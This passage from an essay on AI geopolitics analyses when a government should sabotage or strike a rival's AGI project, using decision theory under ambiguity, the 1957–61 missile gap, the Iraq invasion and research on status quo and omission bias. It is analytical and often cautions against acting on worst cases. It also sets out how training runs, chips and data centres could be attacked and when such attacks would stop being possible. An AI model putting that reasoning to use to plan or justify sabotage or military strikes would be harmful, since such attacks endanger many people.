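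These limits affect Washington and Beijing differently. The American government could demand the unredacted evidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. A Chinese leader would have to steal it, although Arnold thinks lax security at American companies makes China's task the easier one for now. What an American president learned at home would also help in judging China, because if AI greatly speeds up research at one company, it will probably do so at others with similar models and enough chips. The belief that AI greatly speeds up research was the most important one in the earlier estimate of *p*, and a president can investigate it without spies in China, though spies would still have to find out whether a Chinese project had got that far.

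A leader could also have an accurate description of the rival's system and still not know whether it would decisively shift the balance of power. IAPS observes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development through espionage.

### What would put the project out of reach?

Until the rival finishes training a model, an attack can destroy the training run or the chips it needs. After that, the model is a file of *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a single hard drive. Once the rival has hidden a few copies, an attack can only delay the rival's use of the model by destroying the chips that run it.

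A rival can protect its chips by burying them or spreading them among many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes growing success in training models across many smaller clusters. But IAPS points out that computing power is still very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, and that defending it would take so much time and money that others could catch up. So an attack could, in principle, remain possible for some time after the rival starts protecting its chips.

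AI could also help with the defence. A system that is good at finding software flaws can fix those in its owner's computers before an intruder gets in. Better air defences would take longer, because somebody has to manufacture them. The chance for covert sabotage may therefore disappear well before the chance for an open strike. A leader who postponed sabotage until the evidence was good might find that only bombing could still work.

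An agency might detect some of this in advance. Excavating a large underground site takes a long time, and seismic monitoring can detect activity below ground, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that these methods alone may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. But copying the weights could take a few hours and leave nothing to photograph. IAPS suggests that people who want rivals to be able to stop each other might even favour weaker computer security, because it would let each side see more of the other's projects. Weaker security would also make the weights easier to steal.

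An attack may become less effective gradually, so the leader should consider more than the day when it becomes impossible. In the earlier example, *L* was 100, *C* was 10 and *p* was 30 per cent. Suppose the leader can wait for a perfect answer and will certainly still be able to attack, but the attack's chance of success will be lower than today's 80 per cent. Waiting is better if that chance stays above about 57 per cent.

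Stronger evidence that the project is decisive also justifies an attack with a lower chance of success. With *p* at 30 per cent, an attack is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in three chance of working. If the leader knows that the project is decisive, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. This partly offsets what the leader loses by waiting, although the attack would probably fail.

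### Does fast progress leave time to decide?

If AI progresses slowly, intelligence agencies have more time to learn about a rival's project, but competitors also have more time to copy it, so the rival may never get a decisive lead. If progress is fast, the rival is more likely to get that lead and there is less time to stop it. IAPS expects something in between, with AI going from automating research to superintelligence over months or years. That would probably be slow enough for another government to notice and fast enough for the lead to matter. Arnold is less confident, and mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days. No government could gather evidence and debate a war in that time. Even a takeoff lasting months could be too fast if an intelligence agency took four months to notice it.

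An adviser who averages over fast and slow progress will be too optimistic about waiting. In the earlier estimate of *p*, the project was decisive in about 58 per cent of the fast cases and 0.3 per cent of the slow ones, and the two were equally likely. Suppose that in 40 per cent of the fast cases and all of the slow ones, the answer arrives while an attack is still possible. The average is 70 per cent, just enough to justify waiting if *L* and *C* are unchanged and *e* is 0.8.

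The leader should use the *q* for decisive projects instead of that average, because losing the chance to attack does harm only if the project is decisive, and nearly all the decisive projects are in the fast cases. This *q* is about 40 per cent, so the leader should attack now. If *C* were 20 instead of 10, waiting would still be right, so the correction matters most for attacks with a low *C*, such as sabotage.

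Forecasters have recently come to expect faster progress. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the team member who expected the fastest progress gave this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, was enough to change the whole team's forecast within a week, and an agency's estimate could shift from years to months just as abruptly.

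Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but doubts that an explosion must follow. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments. That rules out the strongest claims that chips will hold research back, though a shortage could still slow it later. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

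*When AI Builds AI*, by the research centre CSET, describes a workshop in July 2025 where experts were already divided over automated research. Some thought it could cause major strategic surprise, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The second view has been much harder to hold since November. Davidson's doubt is now the more serious one, and it matters for the six-month warning because a project could speed up impressively and then stall before its lead became decisive. To judge whether a project would stall, a leader would need to know about its bottlenecks, and Anthropic kept that information out of the public version of METR's assessment.

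### The missile gap, 1957–61

Waiting for better intelligence has worked before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. In November the Gaither Report, a study for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, which draws on a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960–61, with thousands to follow. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

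In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, when the United States had about forty. The estimate also changed Ellsberg's mind about what the Soviet Union wanted. Its leaders could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test but chose not to, which was hard to reconcile with a plan to conquer the world. If the United States had attacked in 1958 to prevent the missile gap, it would have started a nuclear war over missiles that the Soviet Union did not go on to build.

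The false alarm did harm even without an attack. The United States rushed to build missiles, and Belfield thinks this may have brought forward the stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. Revealing the truth was also risky. In October 1961 a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech to let Soviet leaders know that the United States had seen through their bluff. They took it as a deliberate humiliation, and it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. This episode doesn't fit very well with Kreps's hope that better knowledge would calm a rivalry.

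The missile gap also offers little reassurance about timing. The agencies had expected the Soviet missiles to be ready by 1960–61, and the corrected estimate came in 1961. If the original forecast had been right, better intelligence would have confirmed it just as the missiles were going into service, or a year or two afterward. The answer came in time because the danger wasn't real. The case shows that *p* can be much lower than frightened experts think, but it provides little evidence about *q*.

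An AGI project would be harder to check than a missile force. Four missiles were too few for a disarming attack, and analysts could look for the launch sites that hundreds would have needed. A rival could secretly copy a finished AGI, but not the chips needed to run it, so counting data centres could still rule out some of the worst fears, much as counting missiles did.

Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", so the truth was less alarming than his claims. A government that expected sabotage would instead have good reason to make its AI project look weaker than it was, as Arnold warns, even if its companies were boasting to investors. A leader who waited would then be more likely than Kennedy was to learn that the rival was stronger than it had seemed.

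A leader also can't assume that fears of a rival's lead are usually mistaken. Belfield chose the missile gap because it was a mistake. He also mentions the opposite error, when American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

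## Does not knowing the odds favour waiting or striking?

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked how people choose when they don't know the odds. The leader with the six-month warning is in that position. The rule for attacking requires a single number for *p*, the probability that the rival's project is decisive. When one adviser estimates 5 per cent and another 50, the leader may reasonably put little trust in any single number.

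### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour. The other could have any number of red balls from none to 100. Someone draws a ball, and a correct bet on its colour wins $100.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. But whether they have to bet on red or on black, they would rather draw from the urn with 50 of each. No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring that urn for red implies that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. The two chances would then add up to less than 100 per cent, which is impossible because every ball is red or black.

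In another version, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. Yet they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". A yellow ball wins both of these bets, so this preference suggests they think black is more likely than red.

The rule for attacking rests on expected-utility theory, which assumes that people act as if they gave every event a probability and chose the option with the best average result. The statistician Leonard Savage had derived this from a few principles of rational choice. The yellow balls test one of these, the *sure-thing principle*, that a person's preference between two options should not depend on events in which both give the same result. Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people, including Savage,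 broke the principle with their choices and wanted to keep them even after seeing that these conflicted with it.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, and the effect may be weaker than its reputation. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve later ran an experiment with a similar urn, reported in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, and found that ambiguity aversion played only a secondary role. The assumption that subjects treated the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their choices better than ambiguity aversion did.

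Ellsberg thought ambiguity was greatest when information was scarce, unreliable or conflicting. His examples included research results and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and a rival's secret AGI project involves both. He also expected people who dislike ambiguity to favour the status quo, because they usually think they know the odds of carrying on as before. This would help explain why a leader might keep postponing an attack.

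But he warned that such confidence could be self-deceptive. Another month of peace feels familiar to a leader, although nobody has ever lived next to a rival with AGI. People in Ellsberg's experiment could choose an urn whose contents they knew, but the leader has no such option, because the consequences of holding back are about as obscure as those of a war.

### Judging each option by its worst plausible odds

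Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that someone with too little information to settle on one probability considers a whole set of them. The person works out the expected result of each option under every probability in the set, keeps only the worst result, and chooses the option whose worst result is best. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

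*V*(*f*) = min E<sub>π</sub>[*u*(*f*)], taken over every plausible probability π

where *u* measures how good each outcome is and E<sub>π</sub> is the average under π. This fits the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. A bet on red from the unknown urn might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on black, while either bet on the known urn has an even chance.

In the earlier example, the loss *L* is 100, the cost *C* is 10 and an attack has an 80 per cent chance of working. If the leader's best guess for *p* is 10 per cent, never attacking has an expected loss of 10 and attacking has an expected loss of 12, so on that guess the leader should not attack.

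Now suppose that the leader considers any *p* from 5 to 50 per cent plausible. Both options do worst at 50 per cent, where never attacking has an expected loss of 50 and attacking has an expected loss of 20, so under the worst-case rule the leader attacks. The leader's best guess is the same as before, but being unsure of it is enough to make the leader attack.

Any range for *p* that extends above the break-even value of 12.5 per cent has the same effect, however the leader arrived at the top of the range, and even if that figure came from the adviser with the worst record.

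The decision reverses again if the leader is also uncertain about the cost of war, *C*. If *C* could be as high as 60, attacking has a worst-case expected loss of 70, against 50 for never attacking, so the leader should hold back. The better choice changes when the highest plausible *C* passes 40. Ambiguity therefore favours attacking when only the threat is ambiguous, but can favour restraint when the cost of attacking is ambiguous too.

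### Giving the extremes some weight, but not all

A leader who thinks 50 per cent is possible but unlikely may find the worst-case rule too crude. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let such a person attach a weight to each plausible probability. The value of an option is

*V*(*f*) = E<sub>μ</sub>[φ(E<sub>π</sub>[*u*(*f*)])]

where μ contains the weights and φ reflects how much the person dislikes ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the person simply averages the probabilities and uses the result, as in expected-utility theory. If φ curves so that bad averages count for more than their size, the person is averse to ambiguity. One of the examples that Klibanoff and colleagues give is a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chances and who finds some of the experts more credible than others.

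Suppose the leader gives eight ninths of the weight to the adviser who thinks *p* is 5 per cent and one ninth to the adviser who thinks it is 50 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, the same best guess as before. If the first adviser is right, the expected loss is 5 from never attacking and 11 from attacking. If the second is right, the expected loss is 50 from never attacking and 20 from attacking.

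Squaring each of these expected losses before averaging them represents a dislike of ambiguity. The average is then 300 for never attacking and 152 for attacking, so the leader attacks. Squaring represents a fairly strong aversion, but a mild one is enough to favour attacking. With an exponent of 1.3 instead of 2, the two options are almost level, and any exponent much above 1.3 favours the attack.

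Doubt about how bad a war would be (*C*) changes the result here too. If the leader gives more than 4 per cent weight to *C* being 60 instead of 10, never attacking scores better again, even though the leader's doubt about the rival is larger.

The smooth model also separates how little a person knows from how much the person minds not knowing, which the worst-case rule can mix together. Klibanoff and colleagues treat the worst-case rule, with a given set of probabilities, as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion. The separation is useful in a crisis meeting because two officials who disagree about attacking may have read the evidence differently, which more intelligence could resolve, or they may agree about the evidence and differ in temperament.

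### Staying put unless the case is unanimous

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped the assumption that a person can always rank two options. If one is better under some plausible probabilities and worse under others, the person may have no preference between them. For such cases, he added the *inertia assumption* that people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability they consider plausible.

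Suppose *p* could be anything from 5 to 50 per cent and *C* is 10. Attacking is better than waiting at the top of the range but worse at the bottom, where the expected loss is 11 from attacking and 5 from waiting. Under Bewley's rule, the leader therefore does not attack. Letting *C* rise to 60 strengthens that result. But if new evidence rules out every *p* below 20 per cent and *C* remains 10, attacking is better throughout the range and the leader attacks.

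The table compares the rules. In each bracket, the smaller expected loss comes first. The best guess for *C* is 10 in every row, and the best guess for *p* is 10 per cent in the first two rows and 30 per cent in the last.

| What the leader considers plausible | Using the best guess | Worst-case rule | Bewley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* from 5 to 50%, *C* of 10 | Don't attack (10 against 12) | Attack (20 against 50) | Don't attack |
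| *p* from 5 to 50%, *C* from 10 to 60 | Don't attack (10 against 12) | Don't attack (50 against 70) | Don't attack |
| *p* from 20 to 50%, *C* of 10 | Attack (16 against 30) | Attack (20 against 50) | Attack |

When only *p* is in doubt, the worst-case rule effectively makes the leader follow the most alarmed adviser, while Bewley's rule lets the calmest adviser veto an attack. For example, a leader whose best guess for *p* is 30 per cent should attack rather than do nothing, but under Bewley's rule would hold back if one credible adviser put *p* at 5 per cent.

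Better intelligence can therefore make a leader who follows Bewley's rule more willing to act. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, makes the general point that a person following the rule is more likely to give up the status quo when the range of plausible probabilities is narrower. It also notes that the rule does not help choose between two alternatives that both beat the status quo under every plausible probability. A leader might face this problem when choosing between a strike and sabotage.

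Bewley's rule favours peace only if the leader takes peace to be the status quo, as most do. If the government were already sabotaging the rival's training runs every few months, sabotage would be the status quo, and under the rule it would continue until stopping was better under every plausible probability. A government that had publicly promised to disable any threatening project, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, might also come to see carrying out the promise as the default.

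### Delaying or hastening an irreversible decision

So far the choice has been between attacking and never attacking. Economists who added ambiguity to the theory of irreversible investment reached seemingly opposite conclusions about when to invest.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2007), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found that ambiguity makes a firm more likely to wait. Their simplest example is a firm deciding whether to build a factory this year or wait to see whether next year brings a boom or a slump. Suppose, ignoring interest, that the factory costs 100 and would earn 22 this year, then 180 next year in a boom or 60 in a slump. If a boom has a 50 per cent chance, building now has an expected profit of 42. Waiting, and building only if there is a boom, has an expected profit of 40, so the firm should build now.

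If the firm can't rule out that the chance of a boom is as low as 40 per cent and judges by the worst case, its profit falls to 30 if it builds now and to 32 if it waits. The profit from building now falls by more because a firm that has already built is stuck with its factory in a slump.

In *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, Miao and Wang (2011) showed that ambiguity can also make people act sooner. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 at first and rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. The investor values money one period away at a fifth of money now.

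If each rise has a 50 per cent chance, an investor who sees the value reach 150 should wait to see whether it rises again, because waiting is worth 8 and investing at once earns 5. If the chance of a rise might be as low as 25 per cent, the worst-case value of waiting falls to 4, so the investor invests at once. In this example, the project's value is certain once the investor has paid, so ambiguity affects only the value of waiting.

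Miao and Wang reconcile the two results. If acting removes all the uncertainty, ambiguity makes waiting less attractive and people act sooner. If some uncertainty remains afterwards, ambiguity makes acting less attractive too, and they may delay. In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (2001), Nishimura and Ozaki had themselves found that ambiguity makes unemployed workers accept lower wages. This fits Miao and Wang's explanation, because a worker knows the wage on offer but has to guess at later offers.

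An attack is much more like building the factory than accepting the job, because it creates new uncertainties. But waiting is also ambiguous, because the leader doesn't know *q*, the chance of still being able to attack later.

With the same numbers and a perfect answer on the way, waiting is better than either alternative if *p* is known to be 10 per cent, whatever the value of *q*. If *p* could be as high as 50 per cent, a leader who uses the worst-case rule should wait only if *q* is at least 0.86. Doubt about the rival makes this leader much less willing to wait, because waiting avoids an unnecessary war only when the project is harmless, and the worst-case rule gives that possibility less weight.

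The next table adds doubt about *q* and then about *C*. It gives the worst-case expected loss from each choice.

| What is plausible, with *p* as high as 50% | Attack now | Wait for the answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* is 90%, *C* is 10 | 20 | 18.5 | Wait |
| *q* could be as low as 40%, *C* is 10 | 20 | 36 | Attack now |
| *q* could be as low as 40%, *C* could be as high as 60 | 70 | 46 | Wait |

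Uncertainty about how long the chance to attack will last favours striking sooner, while uncertainty about the war that would follow favours waiting. For an open strike on a nuclear power, the second uncertainty should probably be larger, because the leader can learn something about *q* by watching the rival dig tunnels and disperse its chips, but can't observe a war that hasn't started. The comparison is closer for covert sabotage. If the leader is confident that the victim won't trace it, most of the ambiguity is about what happens if the leader waits.

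### The one percent doctrine and Iraq

The best-known case of a government treating ambiguity as a reason to act came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That November, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney responded that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

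This goes well beyond the worst-case rule. If the leader in the example knew that *p* was exactly 1 per cent, there would be no ambiguity, and the worst-case rule would give an expected loss of 1 from never attacking and 10.2 from attacking. Treating the 1 per cent as a certainty changes those losses to 100 and 30. A better defence of acting on a 1 per cent chance is that the stakes are enormous. With *e* at 0.8, the rule for attacking would justify an attack on that chance if *L* were more than 125 times *C*. The loss from a nuclear attack on a city might be that much greater than the cost of arresting a few scientists, but it is much less clear that it would be that much greater than the cost of invading a country.

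Suskind argued that this way of thinking also shaped the decision to invade Iraq. There were grounds for suspicion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that its nuclear weapons programme was much larger than Western agencies had realised. After the inspectors left in December 1998, outsiders went nearly four years with little direct evidence of what Iraq was doing.

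American intelligence agencies judged in their National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, or within a year if it could get the nuclear material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

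President Bush argued that doubt was a reason to hurry. In a speech that October he said the country could not wait for final proof, "the smoking gun", which could come in the form of a mushroom cloud. His National Security Strategy, published the month before, argued for acting first even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, liked to say that absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. That is true if nobody has looked, but once inspectors had returned in November 2002, each visit that found nothing should have lowered the probability that Iraq had banned weapons, at least a little.

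On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections in Iraq, told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who was in charge of the chemical and biological inspections, thought the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of the work once sanctions ended. He had also let doubt about his weapons persist, partly to deter Iran, and his enemies used that doubt against him.

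The invasion of Iraq was only partly a case of acting on ambiguity. In August 2002 Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so some of the error was overconfidence. But where officials did admit doubt, they dwelt on the worst that Saddam might do while remaining hopeful about the war. Rumsfeld said in February 2003 that the war might last six days or six weeks, and doubted that it would last six months. American troops stayed until 2011, by which time about 4,500 of them and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died.

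In the terms of the example, the administration let *p* rise to 50 per cent but kept *C* at 10. Critics were already warning of a long insurgency and a civil war, and including these in a worst case for *C* might well have reversed the decision. The administration was also pessimistic about *q*, stressing that smuggled material could give Iraq a bomb within a year. But with inspectors in Iraq and American troops on its border, the United States was unlikely to lose the chance to attack in the few months that Blix wanted.

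Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which made this lopsided reasoning easier. An American president considering a strike on a Chinese data centre would find the worst case for *C* much harder to overlook. That gives some protection against repeating the mistake with China, but not with a weaker country.

### Should a leader plan for the worst case?

Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that a cautious person counts the worst possibilities twice, because the best guess already gives them whatever weight the evidence supports. The cautious person answers that the best guess rests on very little evidence. It would be good enough for a bet of pennies, but when a lot is at stake it makes sense to ask how badly things could go if the guess is wrong. Ellsberg thought neither argument was decisive.

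He suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its result on the best guess and its worst plausible result, with more weight on the best guess the more confident the person was in it. Looking only at the worst case would ignore the available evidence. In the example with *p* between 5 and 50 per cent and *C* at 10, the leader should attack if the worst case gets more than about 6 per cent of the weight. If *C* could be 60, the leader should hold back whatever the weights.

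When *C* is 10, attacking adds only 2 units to the expected loss on the best guess, and saves 30 if the alarmed adviser is right. That makes it look like a sensible precaution, but only because the example treats the cost of war as known, and nobody knows the cost of a war with a nuclear power.

In the open strike example, *L* was 1,000, an attack had a 60 per cent chance of working, and nuclear war would cost 5,000. If *p* could be as high as 50 per cent, the worst-case expected loss from never attacking is 500. The strike has a smaller worst-case loss as long as the chance of nuclear war could not be above 5.5 per cent. The worst-case rule therefore favours striking if the highest plausible chance of nuclear war is 5 per cent, and waiting if it is 6. No adviser could honestly defend one of those figures over the other, and an adviser who wanted a particular decision could choose the figure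 that led to it.

This weakness is serious for a leader, who depends on other people to say what is plausible. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and that critics have often called worst-case evaluation unreasonable. A leader can reduce this problem by applying the same standard of plausibility to the risks of waiting and striking. If world domination by the rival is plausible enough to include, so is a nuclear war that starts with a strike on one data centre.

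Gilboa and colleagues also connect the worst-case rule with Bewley's, and the connection bears on how much justification a war needs. In their model, Bewley's unanimity test describes an *objectively rational* choice, meaning that the person making it can convince others it is right. The worst-case rule describes a *subjectively rational* choice, meaning that others can't convince the person it is wrong.

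The second standard seems too low for starting a war. In March 2003 nobody could have proved to Bush that Iraq had no hidden weapons. A leader who plans to kill people in another country, and expose their own citizens to retaliation, ought to be able to convince a sceptical cabinet and at least some allies. In a race to AGI, however, the evidence that would convince them may come too late.

A middle course is to decide using the best guess, then test the decision against the worst cases. If attacking looks slightly better on the best guess but could be catastrophic under assumptions that nobody can rule out, the leader has good reason to keep looking for other options. Espionage or stronger defences at home might reduce the loss whichever adviser is right. An agency can help most by trying to rule out the extremes. In the example, evidence that *p* can't be above 12 per cent would settle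 the argument, whereas evidence that moves the best guess from 10 to 8 per cent would make no difference.

The worst-case rule is most dangerous when both governments use it, because each would expect the other to attack on weak evidence and so have a reason to attack first. If both were also optimistic about how much damage a war would do, they could end up fighting because neither could rule out a one-in-two danger from the other, even if each one's best estimate was one in ten.

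## Are leaders biased towards delay?

In 1973 the American strategist Bernard Brodie described almost exactly the choice in the six-month warning. Preventive war, he said, meant gambling at unlimited stakes for a "highly speculative long-term gain", and he thought politicians were not normally willing to do that. Levy quotes this judgement in *Preventive War* but suspects it underrates the appeal of striking. Psychologists have found tendencies that would support each view.

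### Telling a bias from good judgement

A leader can be right to postpone an attack that is already worth making, so a postponement isn't by itself evidence of bias. A bad result isn't either, because a leader who waits with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the option to attack will still lose it one time in ten. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, accept that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They instead compare the decision with what a well-informed observer with no stake in it would think appropriate.

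Some evidence would help an observer tell whether a leader is biased towards delay. A leader with good reasons for waiting should be less willing to wait when the chance to attack is disappearing, or when intelligence agencies don't expect to learn anything new. A leader who asks for another month anyway is probably biased. It would also suggest bias if the leader said in advance which report would justify an attack, received that report, and then asked for another.

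Another test is to change which option counts as normal. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a version of this in 2006, called the reversal test. Advisers who oppose starting a sabotage campaign could ask whether they would stop one that was already running. If they would neither start it nor stop it, they need a reason to think the present amount of sabotage is right. One possible reason is that starting could provoke retaliation that stopping would not undo. Experimenters can run a cleaner test by offering different people the same options and varying which one is labelled as normal.

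### Sticking with the present course

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, different versions of the same questions, some with a status quo option and some without. In one question, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had four ways to invest it. Some students read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. In 46 of the 66 comparisons across all the questions, an option was most popular when it was the status quo, less popular when there was no status quo, and least popular when another option was the status quo.

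Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the effect in an equation:

share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it when there is no status quo

If two options are equally popular, making one the status quo raises the share of people who choose it from 50 to about 59 per cent. With four such options, the share rises from 25 to about 38 per cent. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found strong support for the effect in three of the four.

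An effect of this size would matter most if the leader was nearly undecided, and the bias was weaker in people with strong preferences. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser suspected that it was larger outside the laboratory, where people may not notice that they have a decision to make. If a briefing ends with a promise of an update next month, the leader may not think of waiting for it as a decision against attacking.

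People can also become attached to their own earlier choices. In another question, students leased aircraft for an airline in each of two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. Of those who got a bad economic forecast in the first year, 43 per cent leased the large fleet, compared with 57 per cent of those who got it in the second year, after a good one. This is weak evidence, because the groups had only 23 and 28 students. A leader making the same mistake might sensibly choose to wait when AGI seemed ten years away, then keep waiting when the estimate fell to six months.

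Real decisions about health insurance at Harvard showed a similar pattern. Only 10 per cent of employees who enrolled for the first time in 1986 chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, but 31 per cent of those who had enrolled earlier were still in it. Fewer than 4 per cent of all members changed plans that year. Some who stayed may have had good reasons, such as keeping their doctor, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that the drawbacks of switching can make staying rational. For a leader at peace, switching means going to war, which is a good reason not to switch and makes the bias very hard to detect in real crises.

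### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

People often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal or greater harm they allow by doing nothing. This is called *omission bias*. Its best-known demonstration is in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990). Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might itself kill the child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival should accept any risk from the vaccine below 10 in 10,000. Most participants wanted the risk to be well below 9 in 10,000, and the reluctant ones would accept about 5 in 10,000 on average (Baron and Ritov, 1994, *Reference points and omission bias*).

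An attack is like the vaccine in that it may kill people to prevent a greater harm. Baron and Ritov mention an even closer case, the argument that governments should not seed hurricanes to weaken them. Seeding might reduce the total damage, but it would hurt different people, and the government would be responsible for that harm. In the vaccine experiment, people became much less reluctant to vaccinate when they read that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. A leader considering a strike on a data centre would not have this reason to be less reluctant, because the strike would kill the rival's technicians now to protect the leader's own citizens later.

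Baron and Ritov call this a bias because it stops people from getting the outcomes they want. Their argument is convincing for a parent whose only aim is to keep a child alive, but less so for a leader, because many people believe on reflection that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. A leader who refuses to attack for that reason has made a moral judgement, which can be part of a fair weighing of the options.

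Ritov and Baron also found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine endangered only a "risk group" and they couldn't test whether their child was in it, even though the overall risk was the same. This seems related to ambiguity aversion, and it could make the unknown risk of nuclear retaliation especially hard for a leader to accept.

Omission bias and status quo bias usually favour the same choice, but not always. Suppose a sabotage programme needs a fresh order every month. Continuing it is the status quo, but letting it lapse requires no action. In a 1992 experiment by Ritov and Baron, people preferred to give up the status quo when keeping it required action, which suggests that the leader might not sign the order. In a later experiment, people showed some attachment to the status quo even when they could not choose to do nothing, so the leader might also be somewhat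 inclined to sign.

Critics have asked whether omission bias extends beyond vaccines, and whether it appears only when people compare an act with an omission side by side. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested both points by giving 313 Americans a story about a tennis player, John, who knows that the club's salad dressing will make his opponent ill. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Each participant read only one version, and those who read about the recommendation judged John more harshly by nearly half a standard deviation. But participants associated more regret with staying silent, whereas studies usually find more regret associated with acting. Fear of regret is therefore an unreliable reason to expect leaders to hold back.

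*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size. However, the plausible range was 0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations, and there was some sign that weaker results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Omission bias may therefore be a better guide to how the public would judge a leader who attacked than to what the leader would choose.

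### Always next month

People also give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, Streich and Levy (2007) review the evidence and use a simple model called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. The model adds to ordinary discounting by reducing the weight of everything after the present by a fixed fraction.

This can lead a leader to postpone an attack endlessly. In the earlier example with a *p* of 30 per cent, an attack cost 10 and prevented an expected loss of 24. Suppose the cost comes immediately, the benefit comes later, and the leader counts anything later at 70 per cent of its value. Attacking today is worth 0.7 × 24 − 10 = 6.8. Attacking next month is worth 0.7 × (24 − 10) = 9.8, because the cost is also in the future and so is discounted too. The leader sincerely plans to attack next month, but when next month comes, the calculation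 is the same and the leader postpones again.

The leader in this example learns nothing by waiting. Someone who counted every month equally would attack today if there were any risk of losing the chance, but this leader would put the attack off unless that risk were above about 31 per cent a month. At 5 per cent a month, the leader would keep postponing and have a 46 per cent probability of losing the chance within a year.

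Streich and Levy also describe the finding that people discount future gains more than future losses. This weakens the prediction, because a rival's dominance would be a loss. Levy therefore thinks discounting could make preventive war more attractive. Streich and Levy themselves applied the model to cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that people who weight the present heavily are more tempted to cheat. A leader with this bias might be slow to attack and also bad at keeping a promise to slow down AI.

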